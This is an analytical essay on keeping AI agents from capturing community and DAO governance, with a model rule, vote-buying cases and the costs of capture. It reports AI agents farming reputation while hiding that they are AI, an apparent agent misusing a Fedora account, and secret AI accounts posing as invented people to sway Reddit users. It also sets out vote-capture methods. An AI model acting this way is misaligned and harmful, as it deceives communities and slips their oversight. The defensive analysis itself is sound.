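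The motion also has no provision for an agent that does harm, and it doesn't require a named operator or disclosure of who gives the agent its instructions. Putting an agent with no known operator on the same footing as a human member isn't really equal, because the members can usually penalize the human. A better version would have given agents equal votes only if someone accepted responsibility for them.

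### What personhood laws leave open

Some US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to answer a lawsuit. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment.

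Neither law governs who may vote in a private community. A chess club in Idaho could let a computer program vote on its tournament schedule, or refuse to. A community that wants to keep agents from voting therefore can't rely on these statutes.

An agent that isn't a legal person can't legally own tokens, even if it holds the only key to a wallet. A rule should therefore refer to tokens that an agent "controls". Otherwise, an operator could argue that the agent owns nothing and the rule doesn't apply. A clause that makes the agent itself responsible for damage would also be useless, since nobody could sue the agent. Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood are also an obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let these systems hold property and make contracts.

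A community that has incorporated must also follow company law. Delaware, for example, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, so members there couldn't elect an agent to the board, even unanimously. But companies are legal persons, which leaves a possible way around the statutes. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US law may allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. Other scholars dispute this, but a community can avoid the question by writing "human being" instead of "person" in its rules.

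### Choosing the words

An agent's output is a poor basis for a definition. A yes-or-no vote has no style to identify an agent by. Text sometimes has a recognisable style, but under Wikipedia's guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions, since some people write like language models.

A community could instead define agents by what they are able to do. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, takes this approach. The minutes of its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) record that the meeting reaffirmed a ban on agent software that can theoretically "wander", after agents had caused trouble for the people running them. Staff can apply this test before any harm occurs, but taken literally it covers many ordinary AI products, which could wander if someone gave them a password and told them to. A narrower test, based on permission, would cover only software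 that can act in the community without a human approving each action, so a member who keeps the password and posts everything personally would stay outside the rule.

The rule should then name the powers it withholds. Members have to combine several clauses of Wikipedia's bot policy to work out that bots can't vote, and an operator with money at stake will look for another reading. The list should start with votes and office. Open-source projects should add the power to accept other people's work, and communities with formal ballots should add the power to start one. The list should end with a general phrase covering powers that nobody thought of.

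An agent can transfer some of these powers, for example by lending its tokens to its operator just before a snapshot. A waiting period after tokens leave an agent's control would stop the simplest version of this, but the agent could still sell its tokens and give the proceeds to its operator, who could buy others. Reputation is easier to control because a community can forbid members to transfer points.

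Disclosure can mean labelling an automated account or admitting to AI help with one's own work. Labelling accounts matters more for governance, because members have to know which accounts to leave out of the count. Libera.Chat discussed requiring a similar marker, called bot mode, for bots that send model-written messages, but had not deployed the feature at the time. The case for making people admit to AI help is weaker because reviewers usually can't check, and most of the burden would fall on honest contributors, since dishonest ones would say nothing. Communities that award voting power for contributions have more reason to ask, but they would do better to limit the award than to trust the answers.

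The rule must also make a human member responsible for each agent. Naming "the operator" is not precise enough, because an operator may be an anonymous account or a company with no assets. If a member is responsible, the community can take away something that person values, such as their own vote. The member also needs the practical ability to stop the agent, or people will just volunteer to take the blame for agents they can't control.

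Finally, the rule must state who can change it. An operator could use false accounts to repeal the rule even if all 100 people who normally vote in the example community want to keep agents out.

| Majority needed for repeal | False accounts needed |
|---|---|
| More than half | 101 |
| Two thirds | 200 |
| Three to one, as in Debian's vote on a ban | 300 |

A higher threshold makes capture more expensive, but not by much if accounts are nearly free. It also allows a minority to preserve a bad rule. With 100 honest voters and a two-thirds requirement, 34 people can block a change that the other 66 want. By contrast, Debian's winning resolution states the project's current position, which may change without another vote. That flexibility suits advice about tools better than a limit on power. A fixed review date makes members less likely to forget a rule that has stopped working. Libera.Chat,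 for example, has put possible changes to its policy on language models on the agenda for January 2027.

### A model rule for the example community

The following rule takes the advice-only approach. It works whether the community counts people, tokens or reputation points.

1. This rule covers AI agents and any other software that can act in the community without a human being approving each action. To approve an action, a person must have read it and be able to explain it. The rule does not cover programs that the community has adopted to count votes or carry out its decisions.
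2. Software under this rule may comment, review proposals and submit work. It may not vote, start a ballot, hold office, accept another participant's work or make any other binding decision.
3. Tokens and reputation points that the software controls carry no votes. Tokens carry no votes for 90 days after they leave its control, and nobody may transfer reputation points.
4. Members may take the software's advice, but a human being must approve each vote, unless the community's rules on delegates provide otherwise.
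5. Each program must have its own account with a label that identifies it as automated. The account's public page must list its operator, its wallets and its tasks. Members who use AI in other ways need not disclose it.
6. A human member must register each account, be able to stop the program and answer for its conduct. Any penalty for that conduct applies to the member.
7. Only human members may change this rule. Each has one vote, and a change needs two thirds of the votes cast. Members will review the rule every year.

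The 90 days are a rough guess. The period should be longer than the time between a ballot's announcement and its snapshot, so that an operator who hears about a ballot can't move tokens in time. The seventh clause also departs from token voting. Without it, someone with enough money could buy the votes to repeal the rule, even if the community wanted to keep it. Like the second clause, it depends on being able to tell humans from agents, which no wording can guarantee.

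### Three borderline cases

Suppose a member named Ana asks a chatbot to draft a security review. She checks each finding against the code, deletes two that are wrong and posts the rest. The rule doesn't restrict her, because she has approved the post, and she earns the usual ten reputation points. She then has the chatbot draft reviews all day and clicks "post" every five seconds. Nobody can read a review in five seconds, so she has not approved these posts and the chatbot falls under the rule. Wikipedia's bot policy is similar in that it makes no distinction between bots and people when careless high-speed editing causes errors.

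Ana's case is harder if she reads and properly understands ten AI-drafted reviews a day and reviewers accept them all. In eight weeks she would have 560 accepted contributions and 5,600 points, more than the 5,500 that won the grant for the security audit in the earlier example. The model rule permits this, and it probably should, because Ana has done real work and can answer for it. If the members think ten points per review gives her too much power, they need to change how they award reputation.

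The second case is a scheduled script that posts a list of open proposals every Monday. It contains no AI model, but the rule covers it because it acts without anyone approving each post. Its operator must register and label it, which takes a few minutes, and it can then keep posting. A rule limited to AI would have exempted this script, but it would also have exempted a simple program that votes yes on every proposal from its operator's company. With the broad definition, members don't have to argue about whether a program is intelligent enough to count.

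The same breadth would also cover a DAO's own voting program, which acts without human approval, so the first clause exempts it. The exemption applies only to software that the community has adopted, so a member can't claim it for a private script. Members who go on holiday may still schedule a vote on a proposal they have read, since a human has approved that particular vote, but they may not do so for proposals that don't exist yet.

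The third case is a company whose agent decides what the company buys, whom it pays and how it votes. The company controls 5,000 tokens. If the agent holds the key to the company's wallet, those tokens carry no votes. The company's legal personhood makes no difference, because the rule requires a human being. If the company has no human member of the community willing to register the agent, the agent can't take part.

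The difficulty comes when the company employs a human to hold the key. This employee reads each proposal, listens to the agent's explanation and votes as the agent recommends, so a human has formally approved every vote. The employee may sincerely agree with the agent, or may expect to lose the job for voting differently. The community could require that anyone who votes for an organisation be free to reject its recommendations. Employment contracts or messages might occasionally prove a breach, but members would usually have to rely on the employee's own account. An agent-run company could also avoid hiring anyone and pay existing members for their votes, which the model rule does not prohibit.

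## Stopping agents from buying votes

A clause against paying members for their votes would close that gap in the model rule for an encyclopedia, where members agree that votes aren't for sale. The clause fits badly in a DAO with token-weighted voting, where each governance token carries one vote and buying tokens is the normal way to join. Such a DAO can instead make it expensive for an outsider to take over a ballot. The cost of capture, which is the least an outsider must spend to decide a vote, measures how well the DAO does this.

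### What the voting software checks

In a typical token vote, the software takes a snapshot of how many tokens each address holds and how many votes other holders have delegated to it. A voter then signs a ballot with a private key. The software confirms that the signature matches the address and adds the recorded balance to the chosen option's total.

None of these steps requires a person. A person and a program produce the same kind of signature, and the balance behind it may come from savings or a loan. For this reason, the Sneed motion would have changed little. To treat people differently, the software would need an outside list of who is human.

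Ethereum traditionally had two kinds of account, one controlled by a single key and one controlled by a program. Excluding the second kind would miss any agent that holds an ordinary key, and it would shut out some people who keep their savings in program-controlled accounts for safety. The difference between the two kinds is also fading because, as *Toward Web 4.0* explains, a recent change to Ethereum called EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account carry code as well.

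### How few holders decide

Anyone who wants to buy a DAO's decision may need to win over very few people. Cong and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Toward Web 4.0*, report that participation averages 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters control 76.2% of the voting power. In the example community, ten of the 100 voters would hold about 45,700 of the 60,000 tokens. If the ten held equal amounts, any seven of them could outvote everyone else. Messias and colleagues, also covered there, examined more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two large financial DAOs, and found that three to five voters could be enough to decide most outcomes.

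Cong and colleagues also found that, around the time proposals appeared, the people who managed them earned 9.5% more on the tokens than the market's movement would explain. This suggests that they traded on inside knowledge but doesn't prove it, because managers may simply make proposals when a project is doing well. If they did trade on inside knowledge, an agent that buys control of proposals could gain trading profits as well as votes, even when the proposals are harmless.

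Counting the holders in one DAO can understate how concentrated control is, because the same addresses may hold tokens in several DAOs. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps how addresses' holdings overlap across projects.

### When a large holder turns on the rest

A large holder that harms the other members can also reduce the value of its own tokens, so it doesn't always have a reason to harm them. *DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) models the conflict between one large holder, called a whale, and many small ones. The whale can propose something that benefits itself but makes the platform less valuable. If it lacks the votes, it must buy more tokens, and each purchase pushes up the price. It goes ahead only if its private gain exceeds the extra cost of buying plus the loss on its own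 tokens.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose every holder in the example community votes, so a whale needs about 500,000 tokens to pass a proposal. The proposal would pay the whale $50,000 and reduce the total value of all tokens by $80,000. Buying 100,000 tokens costs $2,500 more than their original price, and this extra cost grows with the square of the number bought.

| Tokens held at the start | Tokens it must buy | Extra cost of buying | Loss on its tokens | Result after the $50,000 gain |
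|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | $62,500 | $40,000 | Loses $52,500 |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | $2,500 | $40,000 | Gains $7,500 |
| 700,000 | 0 | $0 | $56,000 | Loses $6,000 |

Only the middle holder attacks, because the newcomer would pay too much for the votes and the largest holder would damage its own property too much.

The journal version, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, finds a similar pattern in 570 DAOs that held votes between July 2020 and September 2024. For each week, it compares the concentration of voting power with growth in the value of users' deposits. Concentration is the sum of the voters' squared shares, so one dominant voter raises it sharply. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower, and growth was lowest where the largest holder had an intermediate share. These are correlations,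 and slow growth may have causes that the data don't capture, but they fit the model and suggest that a DAO should worry about a buyer who is partway to a majority.

In this model, the cost of buying tokens and the loss on the tokens it owns both restrain the whale. Someone who can get votes without owning the tokens avoids that loss and may pay far less.

### Buying the tokens

In the example community, 60,000 tokens normally vote and the treasury contains $200,000. An operator who buys 60,001 tokens at $1 each can outvote the usual voters and take the treasury, making $139,999 even if the tokens then become worthless. Buying that many tokens would raise the price, and members who noticed might vote more of their own tokens, but the average price paid would have to more than triple before the theft became unprofitable.

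*Toward Web 4.0* lists Steem, a blockchain that hosted a social network, among blockchains with known takeover risks. In 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the TRON blockchain, bought Steemit, the company that had built Steem and still held a large stake in its tokens. The network operators whom members had elected froze that stake. Several exchanges then voted with their customers' tokens, which helped Sun replace the operators. Many members left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded Steemit's stake.

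Sun acquired Steemit's votes by buying the company that held the tokens. No tokens moved, so software that watches for large transfers would not have detected the purchase. The exchanges' votes cost him nothing, and they came from the tokens of customers who had probably never thought about the election.

### Borrowing them for a moment

On 17 April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan to win a vote at the Beanstalk project, which lost about $182 million. The attacker kept about $76 million of it, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. The attacker had first deposited some of Beanstalk's own tokens, which gave them the right to make a proposal, and submitted one that would hand over the project's assets. After a required 24-hour wait, they used a single transaction to borrow the money, convert it into voting power, carry out the proposal and repay the loan.

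According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the Beanstalk attacker borrowed more than $1 billion and gained over two thirds of the vote. The function that carried out emergency proposals checked voting power when it ran, not at an earlier fixed point. Beanstalk had paid for a security audit, but the auditor, Omniscia, said that the code in use differed from the code it had examined. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

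Beanstalk had a delay, but it came before the attacker had the votes. For a day, members could see a proposal from someone with little voting power, which probably didn't look dangerous. Once the attacker had the votes, members had no time to respond. A delay between the result and the payment would have let them see that the theft had been approved while the money was still in place.

Recording balances before voting opens stops people from voting with flash loans, but not with ordinary loans held overnight. In a 2025 debate about vote buying at Arbitrum, a large DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum, one delegate pointed out that 10 million ARB tokens were available to borrow from a single lending market. The depositors might not know that a borrower could vote with their tokens.

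### Renting them

That debate began after someone rented votes openly. Token holders delegate their votes to a service called LobbyFi, which sells the use of them to anyone. In April 2025 a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's Oversight and Transparency Committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* (2025), so the buyer paid about 0.15% of their value. In an earlier ballot on a different question, a buyer had paid 0.0652 ETH, roughly $130 at the same exchange rate, for about 20.1 million votes.

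LobbyFi published its reasoning for the price, estimating that a seat was worth about 66 ETH to the winner in pay and bonus, and offered its votes for a flat 5 ETH. The candidate who received the votes said he hadn't asked for them. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reported that the purchase had helped secure him a seat, but delegates writing in the Foundation's thread after the election indicated that it had failed. Some said they had seen the sale and moved their own votes to other candidates.

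At these prices, capturing the example community would cost very little.

| How an operator gets 60,001 votes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buying the tokens at $1 each | $60,001, minus any resale value |
| Renting at an assumed 1% of their value | About $600 |
| Renting at the rate from Arbitrum's election | About $90 |

Members would need to have offered 60,001 tokens for rent, about 6% of the supply. This is plausible when 94% of tokens don't vote and their owners earn nothing from the votes. At Arbitrum, one wallet had supplied about 98% of LobbyFi's votes.

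Nothing suggests that any of these buyers was an AI agent, but the work would suit one. LobbyFi's calculation compares what a decision is worth with what the votes cost. A person might do this for one election, but an agent could do it for every open ballot in hundreds of DAOs and buy only when the votes cost less than the decision is worth. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares several such services, including Event Horizon, which decided not to use its votes in Arbitrum's committee election because it wanted to stay out of election disputes. A DAO can't rely on every seller doing the same.

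### Letting a company hold them

An operator can also hold votes through a company, which can own both tokens and shares. A register of shareholders will list only the company's name. Shawn Bayern describes an arrangement in which a founder sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company continues to exist, and the program decides how it votes. If this works, an agent could use the company to vote shares in ordinary businesses as well as tokens in DAOs.

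An operator hardly needs Bayern's disputed reading of the law, because a company with one inattentive human owner can follow an agent's advice just as faithfully. The memberless version matters mainly because members would find nobody behind the votes to question or penalise. *Toward Web 4.0* treats several related issues as unsolved, including whether code can serve as a charter that limits an agent's authority, and how liability passes from a user to an agent and then to other agents it employs.

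A community can avoid these legal questions by counting an organisation's votes only if a human member controls its wallet and is accountable for how it votes. But a change of ownership, like the one at Steemit, can suddenly give a new person control of an approved company. Organisations should therefore have to report such changes and register again before their next vote.

### Holding periods and lock-ups

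A holding period counts only tokens that a voter has owned for some time, such as the 90 days before the ballot is announced. It blocks votes bought with flash loans or overnight loans, and anyone who buys tokens in response to a sudden opportunity will be too late to vote with them. But a buyer can plan ahead and wait, which is easy for an agent. At 5% annual interest, holding $60,001 of tokens for 90 days costs about $740, plus the risk that the price falls.

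Rented votes pass the test easily. The main wallet behind LobbyFi had received its tokens in November 2023, about 17 months before the committee election, so its votes would have counted even under a one-year holding period. Renting also gets around snapshots. Tokens bought after the snapshot carry no votes in that ballot, but a renter can immediately use votes that the holder already had at the snapshot. One delegate at Arbitrum thought this unfair to ordinary voters, who can't add to their voting power once a ballot has begun.

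A lock-up prevents voters from selling their tokens for a period after they vote, so they share the loss if the decision lowers the price. Han and colleagues describe this as illiquidity aimed at whales, since ordinary members who weren't planning to sell hardly notice it. The journal version reports that weekly growth in DAOs that give extra voting power for locking tokens was 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher than in other DAOs, and 8.4 to 9.0 points higher than in similar DAOs. These differences are very large, and some of the effect may come from the kind of project that chooses lock-ups.

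Lock-ups can't deter a theft worth more than the locked tokens. An operator who steals $200,000 can afford to lose all $60,001. Rewarding long locks with extra votes may also concentrate power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* finds that staking, along with registration and delegation, reinforces the centralisation of voting power. A lock-up with no bonus votes avoids part of this problem.

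Several Arbitrum delegates preferred to make renting out votes less attractive to token owners. If a DAO paid owners to stake their tokens and didn't let them rent out the votes from staked tokens, they would have to give up that income to sell their votes. At an assumed 3% a year, $6.5 million of tokens would earn about $3,750 a week. That is far more than LobbyFi usually made from a sale, sometimes under $20, but less than the $10,000 it received for the contested election. The DAO would also have to pay stakers every week, even when nobody was trying to buy votes.

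### Delay, vetoes and limits on spending

A delay between a vote and its execution gives members time to respond. Arbitrum waits eight days before a technical upgrade takes effect, and its Security Council, a group of twelve with emergency powers, can veto the upgrade during that time. For spending proposals, the Arbitrum Foundation suggested first sending the money to a trusted group that could return it if the votes turned out to be bought.

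A delay without a veto would give members time to sell their tokens before the treasury emptied, but no way to stop the payment. Delay also does little in an election, where the harm comes from who holds the office for the next year.

The veto body needs protection too. In a later election at Arbitrum, a security firm called blockful paid 1.4 ETH for LobbyFi's votes and used them to run for a seat on the Security Council. The firm explained in *Governance Security* that it wanted to expose the risk and would resign if it won. It did not win, because delegates with unused votes pushed it out of the top six. Critics replied that blockful had created the danger it was offering to study, and that even a friendly winner's resignation would have left the council a member short or forced it to find a replacement.

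The council needs nine of its twelve members to act, so four hostile members could block an emergency upgrade. blockful later estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth about $8.5 million. That price offers less protection than it seems to, because votes have been cheap to rent. blockful also noted that the exchange Binance held over 800 million ARB, enough to remove council members by vote. Exchanges used their holdings in a similar way at Steem.

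Some designs limit how much a successful vote buyer can take. Agostinelli's *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles* proposes this for DAOs that fund physical projects, such as animal shelters. Human inspectors visit each site and judge how much money it can use. The median of their estimates becomes the most that token holders can approve. A request for $500,000 might then be capped at $12,000, however many votes its supporters bought.

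One objection, raised in a reply to the proposal, was that buyers would now bribe the inspectors. A median removes the effect of one dishonest estimate but not of several coordinated ones. The suggested remedy was a deposit that inspectors would lose if someone later proved them wrong. Agostinelli answered that a $10,000 deposit would exclude honest volunteers in poorer regions. For the example community, a spending limit is easier but not enough on its own. If votes rent for $600, a limit of $5,000 per ballot would still leave an attacker $4,400 ahead.

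### Votes that nobody can sell or see

A DAO could stop agents from buying votes by making votes non-transferable. It would issue each member votes that its software blocks from moving to another address, and sell separate tokens without votes to raise money. This would end open-market purchases and loans of voting tokens. The DAO would also have to stop members from delegating their votes to sellers, because LobbyFi could sell votes without owning its customers' tokens.

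Members can still sell their private keys. This is awkward for people, because the seller has to trust the buyer not to misuse anything else the key controls, and the buyer has to trust the seller not to keep a copy. Selling is easier when an agent's account exists only to vote, since its operator can hand over the whole account. If a company holds non-transferable votes, its owner can also transfer control of them by selling the company.

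Secret ballots make it harder for a vote buyer to check that a bribed voter kept the bargain. A member could take $50 from an operator and vote the other way. Secrecy works well when a buyer has to deal with many separate voters. Arbitrum's committee election was already secret in this sense, and the candidate said he had no way to confirm that the purchased votes had gone to him. The sale went ahead because LobbyFi cast the votes itself, so the buyer had to trust only one seller, which wanted repeat business.

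Agents may weaken ballot secrecy further. Some computer chips have a protected area that can certify which program ran inside it. An agent running there could perhaps prove to a buyer that it will vote as promised, which a person in a private voting booth can't do. Secrecy can also hide vote buying, and Arbitrum's delegates responded to the purchase only because they knew about it. Several of them opposed banning LobbyFi because they expected a ban to drive sales into private messages. The Foundation favoured penalties where the evidence was indisputable. A reasonable compromise is to keep individual ballots secret but require large holders to publish whom they have delegated to and on what terms.

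### A second chamber

A community can require large decisions to pass both the token vote and a council that members elect with one vote each. An operator who rents 60,001 votes for $600 still needs the council's approval. Unlike Arbitrum's Security Council, this council isn't elected by token-weighted vote, so buying more tokens doesn't help the operator capture it.

The operator could capture the second chamber by registering 101 false accounts to outvote the 100 people who normally vote, unless the community checks that each voter is one human being. Even with perfect checks, the operator could offer $20 each to 101 of the 900 members who never vote. That costs $2,020, which brings the total for capturing both chambers to about $2,620. The second chamber mainly adds a risk of exposure, since someone has to make an improper offer to 101 real people, and one of them may tell the others.

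The council also lets people without tokens veto decisions by those who bought them. Investors may dislike this, and members could use the veto to block a fair decision. Limiting the veto to payments above a certain size and to changes in the voting rules keeps most of the protection.

### Why quadratic voting invites splitting

Quadratic voting is designed to make buying many votes expensive. In its original form, each voter has a budget of credits, and casting V votes on a question costs V² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, ten votes cost 100, and 100 votes cost 10,000. People can express a strong preference, but dominating a ballot soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Lalley and Weyl proved that, under certain conditions, only quadratic pricing is efficient regardless of how strongly different people feel.

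The sum changes if the buyer has more than one identity. With k identities, each casts V/k votes at a cost of (V/k)² credits. The total is k × (V/k)², which simplifies to V²/k. An operator who wants 100 votes therefore pays:

| Identities | Votes from each | Total cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

With 100 identities, the penalty disappears and each vote costs one credit, as in ordinary token voting. Agents are well suited to running those identities.

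Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person removes false identities, but a buyer still has an incentive to spread the purchase across many accounts. An operator can pay 100 real people to cast one vote each, using 100 credits between them. *Toward Web 4.0* cites numerical examples by Tamai and Kasahara in which quadratic voting was more vulnerable to this kind of bribery than linear voting. It also cites Benhaim and colleagues, who found that when voters want the same result but some know more about the proposal, the rising cost of votes can lead the better-informed voters to abstain. A DAO that admits agents might well create this gap in knowledge.

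Han and colleagues point out that a thin market has a similar effect without this weakness. When few tokens are for sale, each purchase raises the price of the next, whether one wallet or 100 do the buying. The protection shrinks as ownership becomes more concentrated, because a large holder needs fewer extra tokens. A thin market is also an odd basis for a rule, since members suffer too when they can't sell.

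### Capping the agents' share

A community that accepts some agent votes can cap their share of the votes cast. Let A be the agents' votes, H the votes cast by humans and τ the largest share that agents may have. The rule is:

A ≤ τ(A + H)

Moving the agents' votes to one side gives A(1 − τ) ≤ τH, and so:

A ≤ τH / (1 − τ)

With 60,000 human votes and a cap of 10%, agents may have at most 6,666 votes. This is slightly more than one tenth of 60,000 because the agents' own votes enlarge the total. If agents cast 20,000 votes, the software can count each as a third of a vote, which brings them down to the limit without anyone having to choose which agents to exclude. It can calculate this weight only when voting closes, because the weight depends on how many humans voted.

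The bounded-influence property in *Toward Web 4.0*, which no current DAO enforces, limits agents to a fraction τ of total voting power instead. The difference is large when turnout is low. In the example community, which has 1,000,000 tokens of total voting power, a 10% cap would let agents hold 100,000. If agents voted with all of them and humans cast their usual 60,000 votes against, the agents would have 62.5% of the votes cast and win every time. To keep agents to 6,666 votes, the community would have to set the cap at about 0.67% of total voting power. This version lets everyone know the limit before voting starts, but a community that copied the formula with a typical percentage such as 10% would have almost no protection.

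Neither version limits an agent that doesn't declare itself, so the cap takes votes mainly from honest operators. Suppose an operator has 30,000 tokens. At most 6,666 votes count if it declares its agent, but all 30,000 count if it doesn't. The software also adds those undeclared votes to the human total, which raises the allowance for declared agents.

According to *Toward Web 4.0*, enforcement also requires resistance to Sybil attacks, which no current standard guarantees. The survey's formal identity requirement only prohibits two agents from sharing an identifier, so an operator with 100 agents can meet it by giving each agent its own identifier.

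A cap is still useful where most operators are willing to declare their agents, because it stops openly run agents from gradually taking over. A token community has to rely on rules that apply to every voter to limit operators who hide theirs. For large payments, the most useful combination is probably a snapshot before the ballot, a delay after it, and a veto that no one can buy with tokens.

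## Stopping agents from earning or buying reputation

An encyclopedia or a volunteer software project has no tokens to rent, so an operator who wants influence there needs a good record. Members use a contributor's record to predict how that contributor will behave, and agents make a good record easier to build and to transfer to someone else.

### From contributions to office

Many communities automatically give members more power as they build a record of activity. On English Wikipedia, an account becomes "extended confirmed" once it is 30 days old and has made 500 edits, and no one has to judge the quality of those edits. The account can then edit some of the most contested articles and vote in administrator elections.

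Suppose the example community, which awards ten points per accepted contribution, attaches privileges to those points. The table compares a volunteer who gets five contributions accepted a week with an agent that gets 20 accepted a day.

| Points needed | Privilege | Volunteer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Review other members' work | 10 weeks | 3 days |
| 2,000 | Start a ballot | 40 weeks | 10 days |
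| 4,000 | Stand for treasurer | 80 weeks | 20 days |

The reviewing privilege probably matters most. Once the agent can accept other people's work, it can accept work from a second account under the same operator, and that account can accept the agent's work in return. The operator can then earn points without convincing any human.

Members can also use reputation points to earn more. According to De Filippi and colleagues, a community can reward members for voting with the majority or for making proposals that pass. An agent that predicts voting results well could collect those rewards without having any view on the proposals.

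Gaining office usually depends on trust as well as a score. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that most Linux systems include. An account called Jia Tan had done useful work on it for about two years and become a co-maintainer before adding the backdoor. According to LWN's *OpenSSF and OpenJS warn about social-engineering attacks*, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, received similar emails under different names, asking it to make the senders maintainers of a popular project. The attempt was easy to spot because the senders had little prior involvement. The same request would look normal from an account with a few hundred accepted patches.

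### When a good record costs little

A record is good evidence of character only if a dishonest person would find it hard to build. Having to work unpaid in the evenings for two years deters most cheats, though it didn't deter the person behind Jia Tan. An agent's operator doesn't have to give up that time. If each accepted contribution costs $0.50 in computing, the 551 contributions that would win the $50,000 grant in the earlier example cost about $276. If members spend 15 minutes reviewing each one, they spend about 138 hours in total, so the community puts more into building the record than the operator does.

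Reviewers are already under strain. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers whose inboxes are filling with AI-written security reports, many without specific details. Tired reviewers are more likely to let weak work through, which makes a track record even easier for agents to build.

In February 2026, an account called "Kai Gritun" showed how quickly an agent could build a track record. The agent emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database software PouchDB, to introduce itself as an autonomous AI agent and offer to contribute. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it cited at least six accepted patches on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as evidence of its skill. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports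 that the account had proposed more than 100 code changes in two weeks. Some went into well-known projects such as Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, where the agent had not disclosed that it was an AI. It then used its accepted work to seek paid jobs from maintainers.

Socket, the security company that employs Lawson, called this reputation farming and warned that someone could later use such a record to help attack widely used software. An operator looking for honest freelance work would have built the same record, and for the first two weeks maintainers could not have known which purpose it served.

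An apparent agent did more visible damage at Fedora, a volunteer project that makes a Linux-based operating system. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance there, wrote to the Fedora mailing list that it was using an existing contributor's account. It had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself and closed others with generated comments. Related accounts submitted patches, and a maintainer of Fedora's installer merged an incorrect one after his objections were met with a stream of generated replies. A colleague wrote that the team had spent a lot of time on what first looked like an eager newcomer, and that the early stage of an attack like the one on XZ could look similar.

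The contributor said that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson couldn't establish whether this was true, or even whether he was writing to the real contributor. He found nothing outright malicious. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, the account has lost its group privileges. If someone did steal the credentials, they gained standing that the contributor had built over years, without earning or buying it themselves.

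### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview to test whether they could earn standing by arguing. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta", and the forum displays each user's total, so deltas give users a public reputation for being persuasive.

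The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some comments came from a model that saw only the post. For others, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history, and the first model tailored its argument to those traits. A third group imitated comments that had earned deltas. In the researchers' draft, the tailored comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

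These figures probably overstate how well an agent could sway a ballot. The forum attracts people who have volunteered to be persuaded, and the human figure comes from ordinary users' comments, not from people asked to be as persuasive as they could. The draft also never went through peer review. Still, the accounts outperformed most regular users on the forum's own measure, and its members didn't expose them. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them afterwards.

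The experiment drew severe ethical objections because no user had consented. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and a university ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment and that the public needed to know about the danger. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. A community that wants to test its own defences can avoid most of these problems by asking its members in advance to agree to occasional unannounced tests.

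### Buying a record

An operator can pay for signs of approval. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lets users give projects stars, and many people take a high count to mean a project is good. In a study first released in December 2024, Hao He and colleagues searched several years of GitHub activity for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, and the number rose sharply in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or phishing. For other projects, fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and later became a liability.

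The method identifies suspicious patterns, so it cannot prove that anyone paid for a particular star. It would also miss a careful seller whose accounts behaved like ordinary users between sales, and agents could easily run accounts that way. The two-month limit is somewhat reassuring for software projects, because their users eventually try the product, but it is less helpful in a ballot that lasts a week.

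A buyer can get around even a score that measures real work by buying an entire account. People sell their accounts too, but their friends often notice a change in tone. An agent's account has fewer such ties, and the seller can include the agent's instructions and memory so that it keeps writing the same way.

### Whether an ERC-8004 identity carries its record

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations, makes it straightforward to sell an agent's reputation. An agent's identity is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that its owner can transfer. The reputation registry files feedback under the agent's number, which stays the same when the NFT changes hands, so a buyer gets the agent's record along with its identity.

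An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) mentioned NFT ownership only as a possible future direction. But it already let an agent change its address while keeping its number, so a sale would probably have been possible anyway. Transfers can have honest purposes. For example, a company that sells its translation business will want to include the translation agent and its customers' reviews. The problem arises when a community treats those reviews as evidence about whoever controls the agent now.

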